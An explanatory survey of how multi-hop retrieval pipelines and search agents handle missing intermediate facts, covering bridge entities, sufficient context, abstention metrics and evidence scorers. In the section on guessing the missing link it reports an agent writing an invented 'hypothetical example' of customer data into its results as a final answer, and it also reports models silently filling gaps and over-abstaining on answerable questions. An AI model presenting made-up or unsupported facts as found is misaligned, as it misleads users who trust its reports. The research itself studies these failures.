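# What language-model pipelines do when an intermediate answer is missing

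## How pipelines answer a question in steps, and what a missing step is

A language-model pipeline is a system in which a language model answers a question in several steps, each using the results of earlier ones. If one lookup is not enough, the system splits the question into parts, finds the first fact, uses it to look for the next, and writes an answer from all the facts it found. Any of these lookups can fail. The system may then guess, accept a useless result, try again, or report that it could not find the fact. A user who sees only the finished answer often cannot tell which of these happened.

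The facts in an answer come from two places. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, distinguished a model's parametric memory, which is what it can recall from training, from a separate collection of documents that people can inspect and update. They named the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever selects the few passages in the collection that best match the question. The system adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes the answer. The original version used Wikipedia as the collection, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

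One retrieval is enough when a single passage holds the answer, but it often fails on a multi-hop question. Such a question requires at least two facts, and the system needs one of them to find or identify the other. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia page does not mention the country. A reader has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then search for Mack Rides. Each of these sub-questions, with its own intermediate answer, is a hop. Mack Rides is the bridge entity, which is the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next and that the question does not name.

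### From HotpotQA to search agents

The term "bridge entity" comes from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, a dataset of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote over pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The workers also marked the sentences that determine each answer, so that researchers could check a system's evidence as well as its answer. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that only 27% of the bridge questions it examined needed more than one hop. Another 35% had a shortcut, mostly because the supplied text contained only one entity of the right type. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* to prevent such shortcuts. They combined single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and discarded pairs in which a trained model could answer the later question with the earlier answer masked.

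In 2022, three prompting methods turned the chain into a working procedure. Self-Ask has the model write sub-questions and sends each one to a search engine. IRCoT, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in the paper with the Lost Gravity example, has the model write one sentence of reasoning, then uses that sentence as the next search query. It adds the results to the paragraphs already retrieved and repeats the process for at most eight rounds. With GPT-3, IRCoT retrieved more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did, by at least 11 percentage points on each of four datasets. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) mixes written reasoning with actions. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) reduces all three methods to one design: decompose, retrieve, reason, repeat. Later systems learned the procedure through training. *Search-R1*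 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to issue its own searches, rewarding it only when its final answer matched the correct one.

ReAct's loop is still the basic shape of an agent, a model that chooses its next step and reads the result before going on. The model writes a thought, which is free text that affects only its own input, and then an action, such as a search for a named page. The surrounding software runs the search and appends the result, called the observation, to the model's input, and the model writes its next thought. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or runs out of steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents, in which the model decides the order of the steps at run time, from older designs, in which the designer sets the order in advance. By that definition,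 a system that searches ten times by a fixed rule is not an agent. The paper calls only fixed-order designs pipelines, but agents are also pipelines in the broad sense that they reach an answer through dependent steps.

### One question and three passages

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" with three short passages. The director passage names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, the birth-year passage gives 1969 as Bong's birth year, and the award passage records that *Parasite* won an award in 2019. Bong is the bridge entity, which links the first two passages. Together, those two passages are sufficient evidence, meaning supplied text from which a reader can derive a complete answer, including every intermediate fact.

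If the birth-year passage is missing, the bridge is still there and the next search is obvious, but nothing in the remaining text gives the birth year. Because the question asks for a year, a pipeline could mistakenly answer with the one in the award passage.

Chen and colleagues always keep the passage that names the film's director. If that passage is removed, the remaining text connects Bong with 1969 and the film with an award, but it doesn't connect Bong with the film. A reader with no outside knowledge cannot answer the question. A system that writes "1969" is still correct, but it got the missing link from somewhere other than the passages.

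Losing the director passage can do even more damage when an agent has to search for its passages, because the agent needs Bong's name to search for his birth year. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to find the party of a governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage stating that Linda Lingle held the office from 2002 to 2010. The passage would score low on a measure of how well it answers the question, because it does not mention her party. But the agent used the name from that passage in its next query, which found the answer.

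In practice, a passage can be missing for two reasons that look identical in the log, as Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. Either no query would have made the retriever return it, or the agent never issued a query that would have. Their example is a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spend the rest of its search budget on Nell's marriage. It then never retrieves the two facts it needs, although both are in the collection.

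Wei and colleagues ran an existing agent design with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Depending on the retriever, 66% to 69% of its wrong answers lacked at least one required passage, and the share rose from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop ones. They then had the agent keep a list of its unanswered sub-questions, without changing the retriever or the collection. With one retriever, wrong answers that lacked a passage fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. The retriever could already find any passage recovered this way, so much of what looks like retrieval failure probably happens because the agent doesn't ask for the missing passage.

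A pipeline can also retrieve the right passage and still lack the fact it needs. Mo and colleagues checked 6,401 hops on MuSiQue and found the needed passage missing in 30.7% of them. In another 27.3%, the system had the passage, but their automated judge could not find the needed fact in the retrieved text. This second figure is uncertain, and drops to about 9% under a stricter count that matches each hop to its own passage. Measures of whether the right document was retrieved count hops with the passage but not the fact as successes.

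Search tools give little warning when an answer is missing. Semantic search always returns its top-ranked passages, even when the answer isn't in its index. By contrast, a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, as Chen and colleagues note.

### What a system can do next

Suppose the director passage is missing and the system has reached the point where it needs a name. It has seven broad options:

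- Guess the link. The system picks a plausible Korean director, say Park Chan-wook, and reports Park's year of birth. Supplying a link that the evidence does not support, and going on as if the search had found it, is hallucinated bridging.
- Skip the link. Only one birth year appears in the text, so the system answers 1969 without settling who directed the film.
- Recall the link from parametric memory. *Parasite* is famous, and most models will know who made it.
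- Search again, with different wording or in a different source.
- Change the plan. The system might find out which award the film won in 2019 and who collected it. This is replanning: new sub-questions, or a new route to the same answer.
- Ask the user who the director is.
- Report failure, ideally stating which fact is missing. Declining to answer because the answer cannot be established is abstention.

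Current models differ in how they handle missing information. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and sorted their reactions to such gaps. Models asked and waited, answered and asked at the same time, stated an assumption and carried on, made the assumption silently, or dropped that part of the task without comment. GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled the gap without mentioning it. In one example, a model silently plans a trip around a car for a user who relies on public transport. The missing information in these tasks is often about the user's own circumstances, so the frequencies may not carry over to missing documents, but models have the same options there.

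Memory is not a very dependable fallback when a search fails. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), agents that answered from memory alone scored 26.1 on average, where a question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. When the same agents searched an index with every supporting document removed, their average fell to 6.2.

A score based only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer reveals little about how the system handled the missing link. "1969" counts as a match whether the system skipped the link, remembered it, guessed it or found it on a second search. A wrong year, an honest report of failure and a question to the user all count as mismatches. Adding a separate category for abstention identifies reported failures, and perhaps requests for help, but still doesn't distinguish between the other five behaviors. A log of queries and passages shows whether the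 system searched again or changed its route, but it often can't be used to tell a guess from a memory, since neither leaves a source.

Answering without support from retrieved text is not rare. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions whose answer appeared in no retrieved document. Yao and colleagues designed one version of ReAct to fall back on the model's memory. If the system had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA, it took a majority vote over 21 answers generated without search. The share of exactly right answers rose from 27.4% to 35.1%, but the score doesn't show which answers were no longer based on retrieved text. Tang and colleagues add that scoring the final answer also doesn't show whether a system failed to retrieve evidence or retrieved it and ignored it.

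Trivedi and colleagues designed a stricter test. They paired each MuSiQue question with a second version that has the same wording, but whose supplied paragraphs don't contain the answer to one step. A system that misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient on either version scores zero for the pair. So a system that correctly guesses "1969" on the incomplete version loses the credit it earned on the complete one.

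### Errors along a chain

Put some made-up numbers on the *Parasite* question. The system gets the right director with probability 0.6. Given the right director, it gives the right year with probability 0.9. With the wrong director it still lands on the right year by luck with probability 0.1. The chance of a right final answer is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

The answer is right 58% of the time, and about one in fourteen of those right answers depends on a wrong intermediate step. Yao and colleagues found a similar proportion when they read a sample of ReAct's correct answers on HotpotQA. Hallucinated reasoning or facts appeared in 6% of them, compared with 14% of the correct answers the same model gave when it reasoned without searching.

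If the system could notice every wrong link and abstain there, it would be right 54% of the time, wrong 6%, and give no answer the remaining 40%. The version that guesses is right 58% of the time and wrong 42%. Guessing therefore raises the final-answer score by four percentage points but increases the rate of wrong answers by 36.

Longer chains are less likely to succeed. Four independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 all succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To get the whole chain right 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time. More generally, Trivedi and colleagues state in *MuSiQue* that if each step succeeds with probability *p*, a system that works through all *k* steps succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵏ. A system that skips to the last step succeeds with some probability *r*, which does not shrink as the chain grows. With *p*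 at 0.9, a shortcut that works 70% of the time is less accurate than the full route on two-hop questions (81%) but more accurate on four-hop ones (66%).

Steps in real pipelines are not independent, but a model that assumes they are comes close to the measured results. Mo and colleagues, using GPT-4.1-mini, judged that the retrieved text contained the needed fact at 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. Multiplying 68.5% by itself for each additional hop would give 47%, 32% and 22%, a slightly smaller decline than the one measured. They explain the decline by noting that later hops ask about entities that only become known once the earlier hops have succeeded.

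### Counting answers and abstentions

A right-or-wrong score leaves out a lot, so researchers also count abstentions and separate questions with sufficient evidence from questions without it. The counts below are invented.

| Evidence supplied | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 75 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| Insufficient | 12 | 48 | 40 | 100 |
| All questions | 87 | 58 | 55 | 200 |

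The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which the system abstains, here 55 of 200, or 27.5%. The wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, 58 of 200, or 29%. The over-abstention rate is the share of questions with sufficient evidence on which it abstains, 15 of 100, or 15%. Comparisons between papers need to account for the denominator, because the same 58 wrong answers are 29% of all questions but 40% of the 145 that the system answered.

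Accuracy in the table is 43.5% (87 of 200), including 12 right answers that the evidence did not support. If the system had replaced all 55 abstentions with wrong guesses, its accuracy would be the same, but its wrong-answer rate would nearly double, to 56.5%.

A model that abstains more often may also refuse questions it has the evidence to answer, so more abstention is not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues told twelve small open models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer. Zephyr-7B still answered 82.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused only 3.0% of those with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, but it also refused 27.0% of those with sufficient evidence.

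## Telling relevant evidence from sufficient evidence

To count over-abstentions, a researcher first has to decide which questions came with sufficient evidence. Relevance is a poor guide. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about the "Page Not Found" error: in which famous laboratory did room 404 hold the central database of error messages? One passage explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page, perhaps because of a typo in the address. This is clearly relevant, but it doesn't mention a laboratory. Another passage places room 404 at CERN, which is enough to answer the question.

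A search tool returns its top passages even when none of them contains the answer. *SURE-RAG* (2026) lists several ways these passages can be insufficient: they may lack a hop, give only partial evidence, mention the right person without the relation needed to answer the question, or contradict each other.

### What counts as sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the notion of sufficient context in *Sufficient Context*. By their definition, a question Q with supplied text C has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace.

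The definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to a new question whose answer nobody has written down. The older test, entailment, checks whether the text supports a particular answer. The definition also allows context to be sufficient but wrong. If a passage mistakenly gave 1970 as Bong Joon-ho's birth year, the *Parasite* question would still have sufficient context.

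On a multi-hop question, the reader may combine facts but may not invent the links between them. If a text states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader cannot conclude where Bob was born. If it also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the reader can conclude that Bob was born there.

The definition allows a reader to use some background knowledge. In another of Joren and colleagues' examples, "Ali lives in Paris" leaves the country unclear because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille settles the question only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France. The definition doesn't specify how much of this knowledge a reader may use, so two careful raters could label the same case differently.

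Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts, then tested automatic raters against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched 81%.

These labels are binary, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out, but evidence can be partly informative. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that no longer gave the answer at all with pages that gave only its broader category. Neither kind of page supports the exact answer, but models abstained less often when the page gave the category. The abstention rate fell from 83.8% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2, another small open model. Many of the additional answers were wrong. When the models could answer in their own words, 17.5% to 45% of their answers to the category pages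 gave only the category, which may be the most useful thing to report.

### Wrong answers from insufficient context

In the most quoted result from this work, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. They do not name the dataset, but the figures fit MuSiQue, where they would correspond to 51 of all 500 sampled questions and 183 of the 277 whose context the rater labeled insufficient. If so, the two rates cover different sets of questions, and some of the increase may come from the second set being harder.

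The instructions may also have contributed. Joren and colleagues told models to answer using only the search results and did not offer "I don't know" as an option. On the 52 hand-labeled pairs with insufficient context, Gemma answered wrongly 34.6% of the time and abstained 55.8% of the time, so the 66.1% is not a general error rate, even for Gemma.

Larger models also abstained less when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decline is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. But all of these 2024 models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient.

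With insufficient context, the stronger models were still correct 35% to 62% of the time. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but some questions had only two possible answers, and the rater was sometimes strict about what counted as sufficient. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes *Mickey's Safari* as a video game and names Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, but it doesn't link the game to the Mickey Mouse series. The rater called this insufficient, although many people would accept the inference.

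A system that abstained whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose all of these right answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the rater's label and the model's own confidence estimate to predict wrong answers, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised Gemma's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by more than 10% at the most cautious settings, but adding the label made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

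Smaller models often answer questions without sufficient evidence, even when they are explicitly allowed to abstain. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the evidence was insufficient. The models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M) of the 300 questions with insufficient evidence. Larger models did not reliably abstain more often. Qwen3 answered 55.3% of these questions with 4 billion parameters, 61.3% with 8 billion and 48.7% with 32 billion. These rates probably don't apply to the best current models, which are far stronger than all twelve.

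### Missing passages and missing facts

A single bad hop can make the evidence for a whole question insufficient, so Mo and colleagues judged each hop separately. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the sub-question and the passages the pipeline had collected so far, but not the expected answer, and asked it whether the passages contained the specific fact needed. For example, a passage that names Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park* doesn't answer the question of where Parker was born.

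By this standard, the pipeline had the fact it needed at 49.1% of the 6,404 hops. Searching the text for the expected answer would have given a higher figure, 59.8%, because a text can contain the right name or number without stating the right relation.

At the remaining hops, either the passage or the fact was missing. Mo and colleagues counted these cases in two ways. In the looser count, they accepted passages accumulated over several hops, and in the stricter one, they matched each hop to its own supporting passage.

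| Outcome at each hop | Looser count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieved, fact found | 2,690 (42.0%) | 2,677 (41.8%) |
| Passage retrieved, fact not found | 1,749 (27.3%) | 598 (9.3%) |
| Passage not retrieved | 1,962 (30.7%) | 3,129 (48.9%) |
| Total | 6,401 | 6,404 |

The looser count has 1,164 more hops with the passage retrieved, but the fact was found in only 13 of them, or about 1%. In the hops that pass the stricter count, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. The same judge would be unlikely to do so badly on the additional hops if it had the right passage, so the looser count probably credits some hops with passages that belong to other hops or that the judge never received, although the paper doesn't confirm this.

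The conclusion depends on how the failures are counted. Mo and colleagues write that passages without a usable fact account for 47% of the deficient hops, so that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures. Under the stricter count, the judge found no fact at 3,259 hops, and the pipeline had the right passage at only 598 (18%) of them.

Even those 598 hops may include many mistakes by the judge. Annotators checked 200 of its verdicts, 100 positive and 100 negative, and agreed with 92%. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge had missed a fact that the annotators found. If about 12% of all its negative verdicts are wrong, it misjudged roughly 390 hops across the dataset. Those errors would tend to fall among the 598, because the judge can only miss a fact that is present.

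Mo and colleagues argue that the facts are absent. They searched the collection for other passages containing the answer, and in 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases none stated the needed fact. With a different retriever, 77% of the failures recurred on hops where both retrievers had found the passage. The recurrence is weak evidence, since the same judge would probably repeat its mistakes. MuSiQue also lists a supporting passage for every hop, so facts missing on this scale would mean that many of its annotations are wrong or rely on unstated inferences. Similarly, Joren and colleagues' rater labeled 55.4% of MuSiQue contexts insufficient, even though the dataset supplies the passages. Either noise in MuSiQue or excessive strictness in both automatic judges could explain these results, and both probably contribute.

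Searching again helps mainly when the passage is missing. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate the judge. It flagged half of the hops, and the pipeline searched again at those. In one version, the pipeline rephrased the sub-question and added three passages, which raised accuracy from 51.9% to 55.6%. In the other, it fetched 20 candidates and kept the three that a more thorough model ranked highest, which raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.3%.

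The gains were 8.6 and 25.3 percentage points when the passage had been missing, while accuracy fell by 0.5 points when the pipeline had the passage but not the fact.

On three-hop questions, searching again at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while searching again only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1. Mo and colleagues suggest that the unnecessary passages misled the model at later steps. On HotpotQA, where questions have two hops, searching again at every hop worked better, with a gain of 9.0 points compared with 5.1 for searching only at flagged hops.

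### How a test gives away its own answer

Tests of sufficiency need examples of insufficient evidence, and researchers usually have to construct them. In fact-checking, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Atanasova and colleagues removed information from the evidence and found that models noticed some kinds of removal more than others. But a construction can leave traces that reveal the right label to a system that never checks whether the passages answer the question. Chen and colleagues illustrate three constructions with the *Parasite* question:

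| Construction | Question | Passages | Missing fact | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was the director born? | Director, birth year | None | None |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | Director | Birth year | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | Director, award | Birth year | Something about the new passage |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | Director, birth year | Birthplace | Wording of the question |

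To measure the giveaways, they paired sufficient examples with related insufficient ones and calculated how often a scoring method ranked the sufficient one higher. Ties count as half, so random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. They then tried scoring methods that ignore sufficiency.

Counting passages is the crudest of these methods. It scored 0.891 on IIRC, a dataset of questions about incomplete Wikipedia text, but only 0.563 on NeoQA, which uses invented news stories. NeoQA's insufficient examples are made by deleting evidence, but its evidence sets range from one to 120 passages, so the count is of little use.

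Substitution keeps the number of passages fixed, but the new passage may be easy to spot. In a version of HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues replaced a needed passage with one drawn from another question. With rarer words weighted more heavily, the typical replacement contained 4.6% of the question's words, compared with 44.8% for the original. A method that looks only at the passage with the least overlap scored 0.941. The award passage in the *Parasite* example is a harder test because it names the film.

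The result of a question swap depends heavily on the new question. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, simple word overlap scored 0.993 when the new questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when they were unanswerable questions that annotators had written about the same passage.

Removing one giveaway from a test can leave others. Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of each HotpotQA pair, so that the least-overlapping passage was usually the same on both. The overlap method's score dropped to 0.510, but a simple classifier trained only on the words in the passages, without the question, still scored 0.743. So a high score on a test like this doesn't establish that a system can recognize sufficient evidence unless crude methods do badly on the same examples.

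### Scoring the evidence before answering

Chen and colleagues also built a scorer, RINSE, that rates the evidence before any model writes an answer. It combines three components, which they call readers:

- The content reader splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the passage that best matches each one. A piece with no good match suggests that the evidence omits part of what the question asks.
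- The span reader looks in each passage for a stretch of text that could be the answer, and compares it with the option that the passage has no answer. It keeps the best result from any passage.
- The cross-passage reader runs a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, over the question and the five most relevant passages together. It measures how far the model's internal state lies in the direction that separates sufficient from insufficient examples in the training data.

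Given the director and award passages for the *Parasite* question, the content reader should find no good match for the part about being born. The span reader might wrongly accept 2019 as a possible answer because it is a year.

For a question q and a set of passages E, the combined score is

s(q, E) = Σ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

where the sum runs over the three readers. Here hᵣ is a reader's raw score. The term cᵣ(|E|) corrects for the number of passages, because raw scores tend to rise as the set grows. Subtracting the average μᵣ and dividing by the standard deviation σᵣ puts the readers on a common scale. All three then count equally. For each test dataset, Chen and colleagues estimated these corrections without examples from that dataset.

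RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets. GPT-6 Luna, the OpenAI model used as a frontier reference, scored 0.784 when asked directly whether the context was sufficient. RINSE did better on five of the datasets, but Luna led on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.799 to 0.684.

However, the measure favors RINSE. Luna outputs only yes or no, so it often gives both sides of a pair the same label. These ties occurred in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each counted as half correct. If 40% of pairs were ties, for example, a score of 0.784 would mean that Luna ranked 58.4% of pairs correctly and only 1.6% wrongly. RINSE produces a graded score, which rarely ties, but a system that has to decide whether to answer would still need to turn that score into a yes or no.

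Chen and colleagues tried this by placing RINSE in front of the twelve open models and blocking questions that scored below a threshold. On average, the models then answered 51.1% of the questions with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, but also answered only 78.3% of those with sufficient evidence, down from 86.1%. That is a modest gain for a fairly large loss, although RINSE takes little time to run, about 37 milliseconds for a typical question.

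RINSE also loses some of its advantage when both sides of a pair match on an obvious clue. On IIRC, its score falls from 0.926 to 0.773 when both sides have the same number of passages, and Luna scores 0.774 on the same pairs. On HotpotQA, it falls from 0.853 to 0.776 when both sides have the same overlap score, but remains above Luna's 0.709. On MuSiQue, however, RINSE scores 0.835 when the answer's exact wording appears on both sides, slightly above its overall result there.

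Its lowest controlled score is 0.644, on NeoQA pairs with equal numbers of supporting passages. In nearly all of these pairs, the sufficient side had fewer passages in total. The small Qwen model, asked for a yes or no, scored 0.112 on them, far worse than chance, so it apparently treated more text as a sign of sufficiency.

Constructed examples may not resemble real searches. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared the top five passages from two retrievers, using only questions for which exactly one retriever had found all the annotated support. RINSE averaged 0.813 and Luna 0.800. Both sets have five passages, so the number of passages can't reveal which set is sufficient, but the test relies on the annotations to define sufficiency.

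### Predicting failure from search scores

Looking only at the search tool's scores, without reading the passages, takes even less computation. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports that many deployed systems abstain if the best similarity score is too low. Across 11 retrievers and 28 datasets, the paper found that this works poorly on questions that need logical or temporal reasoning. Retrievers give high scores to passages that are on the right subject but violate a condition in the question, such as a date. The gap between the best score and lower-ranked ones was often a better signal.

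*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) combines several such signals to predict whether the top five passages include every passage the question needs. In a pipeline that used a language model to select the passages, the top five lacked at least one needed passage for 39.5% of MuSiQue questions. A simple statistical model estimated the chance of success from nine features, including the best similarity scores for each hop and the number of words in the question. Answering only the half of the questions with the highest estimates reduced this failure rate to 20.6% among the questions answered.

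That improvement requires the system to abstain unnecessarily on many questions. Out of 100 questions, about 60 had all the passages they needed. The system would answer 50 questions, including about 40 of those 60, so it would abstain on about a third of the questions for which retrieval had succeeded. Bacellar calls the failure rate the "confident-wrong-answer rate", but the experiment measured missing passages and did not check whether answers were correct. A model might still answer correctly from memory when a passage is missing, or answer wrongly when it has the passage.

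Bacellar also reports that failures are harder to predict in a simpler pipeline, which takes the top five results of a single search, but that pipeline does worse mostly because it fails more often to begin with. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the success rate among answered questions was 0.556 in the simpler pipeline and 0.790 in the first. Choosing questions at random gave 0.366 and 0.576, so the improvement over chance was similar, at 0.190 and 0.214.

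Setting the threshold is difficult too. Bacellar used half of the questions to choose thresholds meant to keep the failure rate below a target, then checked them on the other half. The failure rate on the second half exceeded the target in 56% to 67% of 2,000 random splits, depending on the target. With a more cautious rule, this happened in 4% to 7% of splits, but when the target was 20%, the rule usually found no acceptable threshold and abstained on every question.

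On MuSiQue, the most useful feature was question length. Length alone scored 0.751, against 0.790 for the full model, and the two tied on another dataset. Longer questions tend to have more hops, so length predicts difficulty reasonably well. But it can't show whether the evidence is sufficient, because the *Parasite* question has the same length whether or not the search has found Bong's birth year.

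Reading the passages catches different failures than checking search scores does. Mo and colleagues compared their classifier, which reads the passages, with a rule that flags low search scores. Only 43% of the hops flagged by either method were flagged by both. The pipeline answered 41.0% of questions correctly when both methods had flagged at least one hop, and 76.6% when neither had flagged any.

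## Guessing the missing link

In hallucinated bridging, a system supplies a link that the evidence doesn't support and continues as if it had found it. The answer "I couldn't confirm who directed *Parasite*, but I believe it was Bong Joon-ho" also contains an unsupported link, but it isn't hallucinated bridging because it marks the link as unconfirmed.

### Four ways to fill the gap

Sometimes the system invents the missing item. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) covers 900 logs of agents working with files and databases. In one, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, could not get its code to process a file of customer records. It proposed a "hypothetical example" of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, then wrote those figures into the results file as its final answer.

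Substitution is harder to spot because the entity is real. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked search agents when the English scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica* released his first number-one pop hit. The scientist is Isaac Newton, who had no pop hits. GPT-5.4 retrieved enough to establish this on its first search, but it continued and answered with the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John. The agent that settled on William Cooper Nell instead of Frederick Douglass made a similar mistake.

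A system can also recall the entity from memory, as most models could with *Parasite*'s director. Or it can skip the hop, as when it answers 1969 because no other birth year appears. Skipping fits the definition less well than the other cases because the system never names an entity. But its answer still depends on Bong having directed the film, and it presents that answer as though the evidence showed that he did.

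It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it recalled the missing link or skipped it, partly because a model can sometimes combine two remembered facts without writing down the link.

### Hard cases

A system that recalls a link from memory and presents it as found in the passages is still doing hallucinated bridging, even if everything it writes is true. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) uses a more lenient rule. It tested 25 models on questions such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", which agents had to answer by moving between Wikipedia pages. If an agent had not visited a page it needed, the researchers asked the model directly for the missing fact, such as who Cornes's brother is, and counted the fact as available if the model answered correctly. This is a sensible way to measure whether an agent knew enough to answer, but it shows only that the model could have recalled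 the link, not that it did. Even under this rule, models almost never declined to answer when they lacked the necessary knowledge.

An inferred link counts as hallucinated bridging only when the evidence doesn't support it. If a passage describes Bong accepting a best director award for *Parasite*, a careful reader can safely infer that he directed it. If the passage only describes him attending the premiere, he could be the director, a producer or a guest. There is no sharp line between supported and unsupported links, just as there is none between sufficient and insufficient context.

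A lucky guess still counts as guessing the link, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the link is true. A system that picks a Korean director at random and gets Bong has done the same thing as one that gets Park Chan-wook. A test with real films would often miss lucky guesses. Using invented films and directors would catch more guessing, because a model can't remember an invented director and is less likely to guess the right one.

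### Removing links from real questions

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often recent models still answer correctly when a link is missing. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max multi-hop questions with all the evidence, then removed the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. For each question a model had originally answered correctly, they calculated the share of removals after which it no longer did. For example, if a model still answered a three-hop question correctly after two of the three removals, the question scored one third. They call the average of these scores the behavioral necessity rate.

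The rate was low on all three standard datasets, at 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. So the models usually still gave the right answer when the evidence for a hop was removed. On MuSiQue, average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 65.4% when Tao and colleagues removed the evidence for one hop, but only to 87.3% when they removed a similar amount of background text.

Some of these answers are not guesses. The remaining text may establish the link somewhere the dataset's annotators did not mark. In other cases, the model has memorized the answer or picks it out from a surface cue.

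Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to block these routes, replacing the real names with invented ones and adding complete chains that lead to wrong answers. In their example, a manuscript by a man's son is in one museum and a manuscript by his nephew is in another, so a model has to identify which relative the question is about to answer correctly. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, while accuracy with all the evidence was still 68.5% to 83.5%.

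This shows that much of the earlier success did not depend on the supplied link. It doesn't show how much came from recall and how much from skipping, because the rebuilt questions made both harder. The necessity rate also doesn't measure how a model fails, so a model that confidently gives a wrong answer after a removal scores the same as one that reports that the link is missing.

### Fictional news with a missing bridge

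Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined that difference directly in *NEOQA*. To prevent models from relying on memory, they had GPT-4o invent 15 storylines of ten events each, about fictional people and organizations, and write 1,800 news articles about them. One question asks what the author of an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about an ethical certification program. Answering it requires knowing that Selvia Renek, the bridge entity, wrote the piece and that Renek questioned whether the program was robust enough to fix systemic problems.

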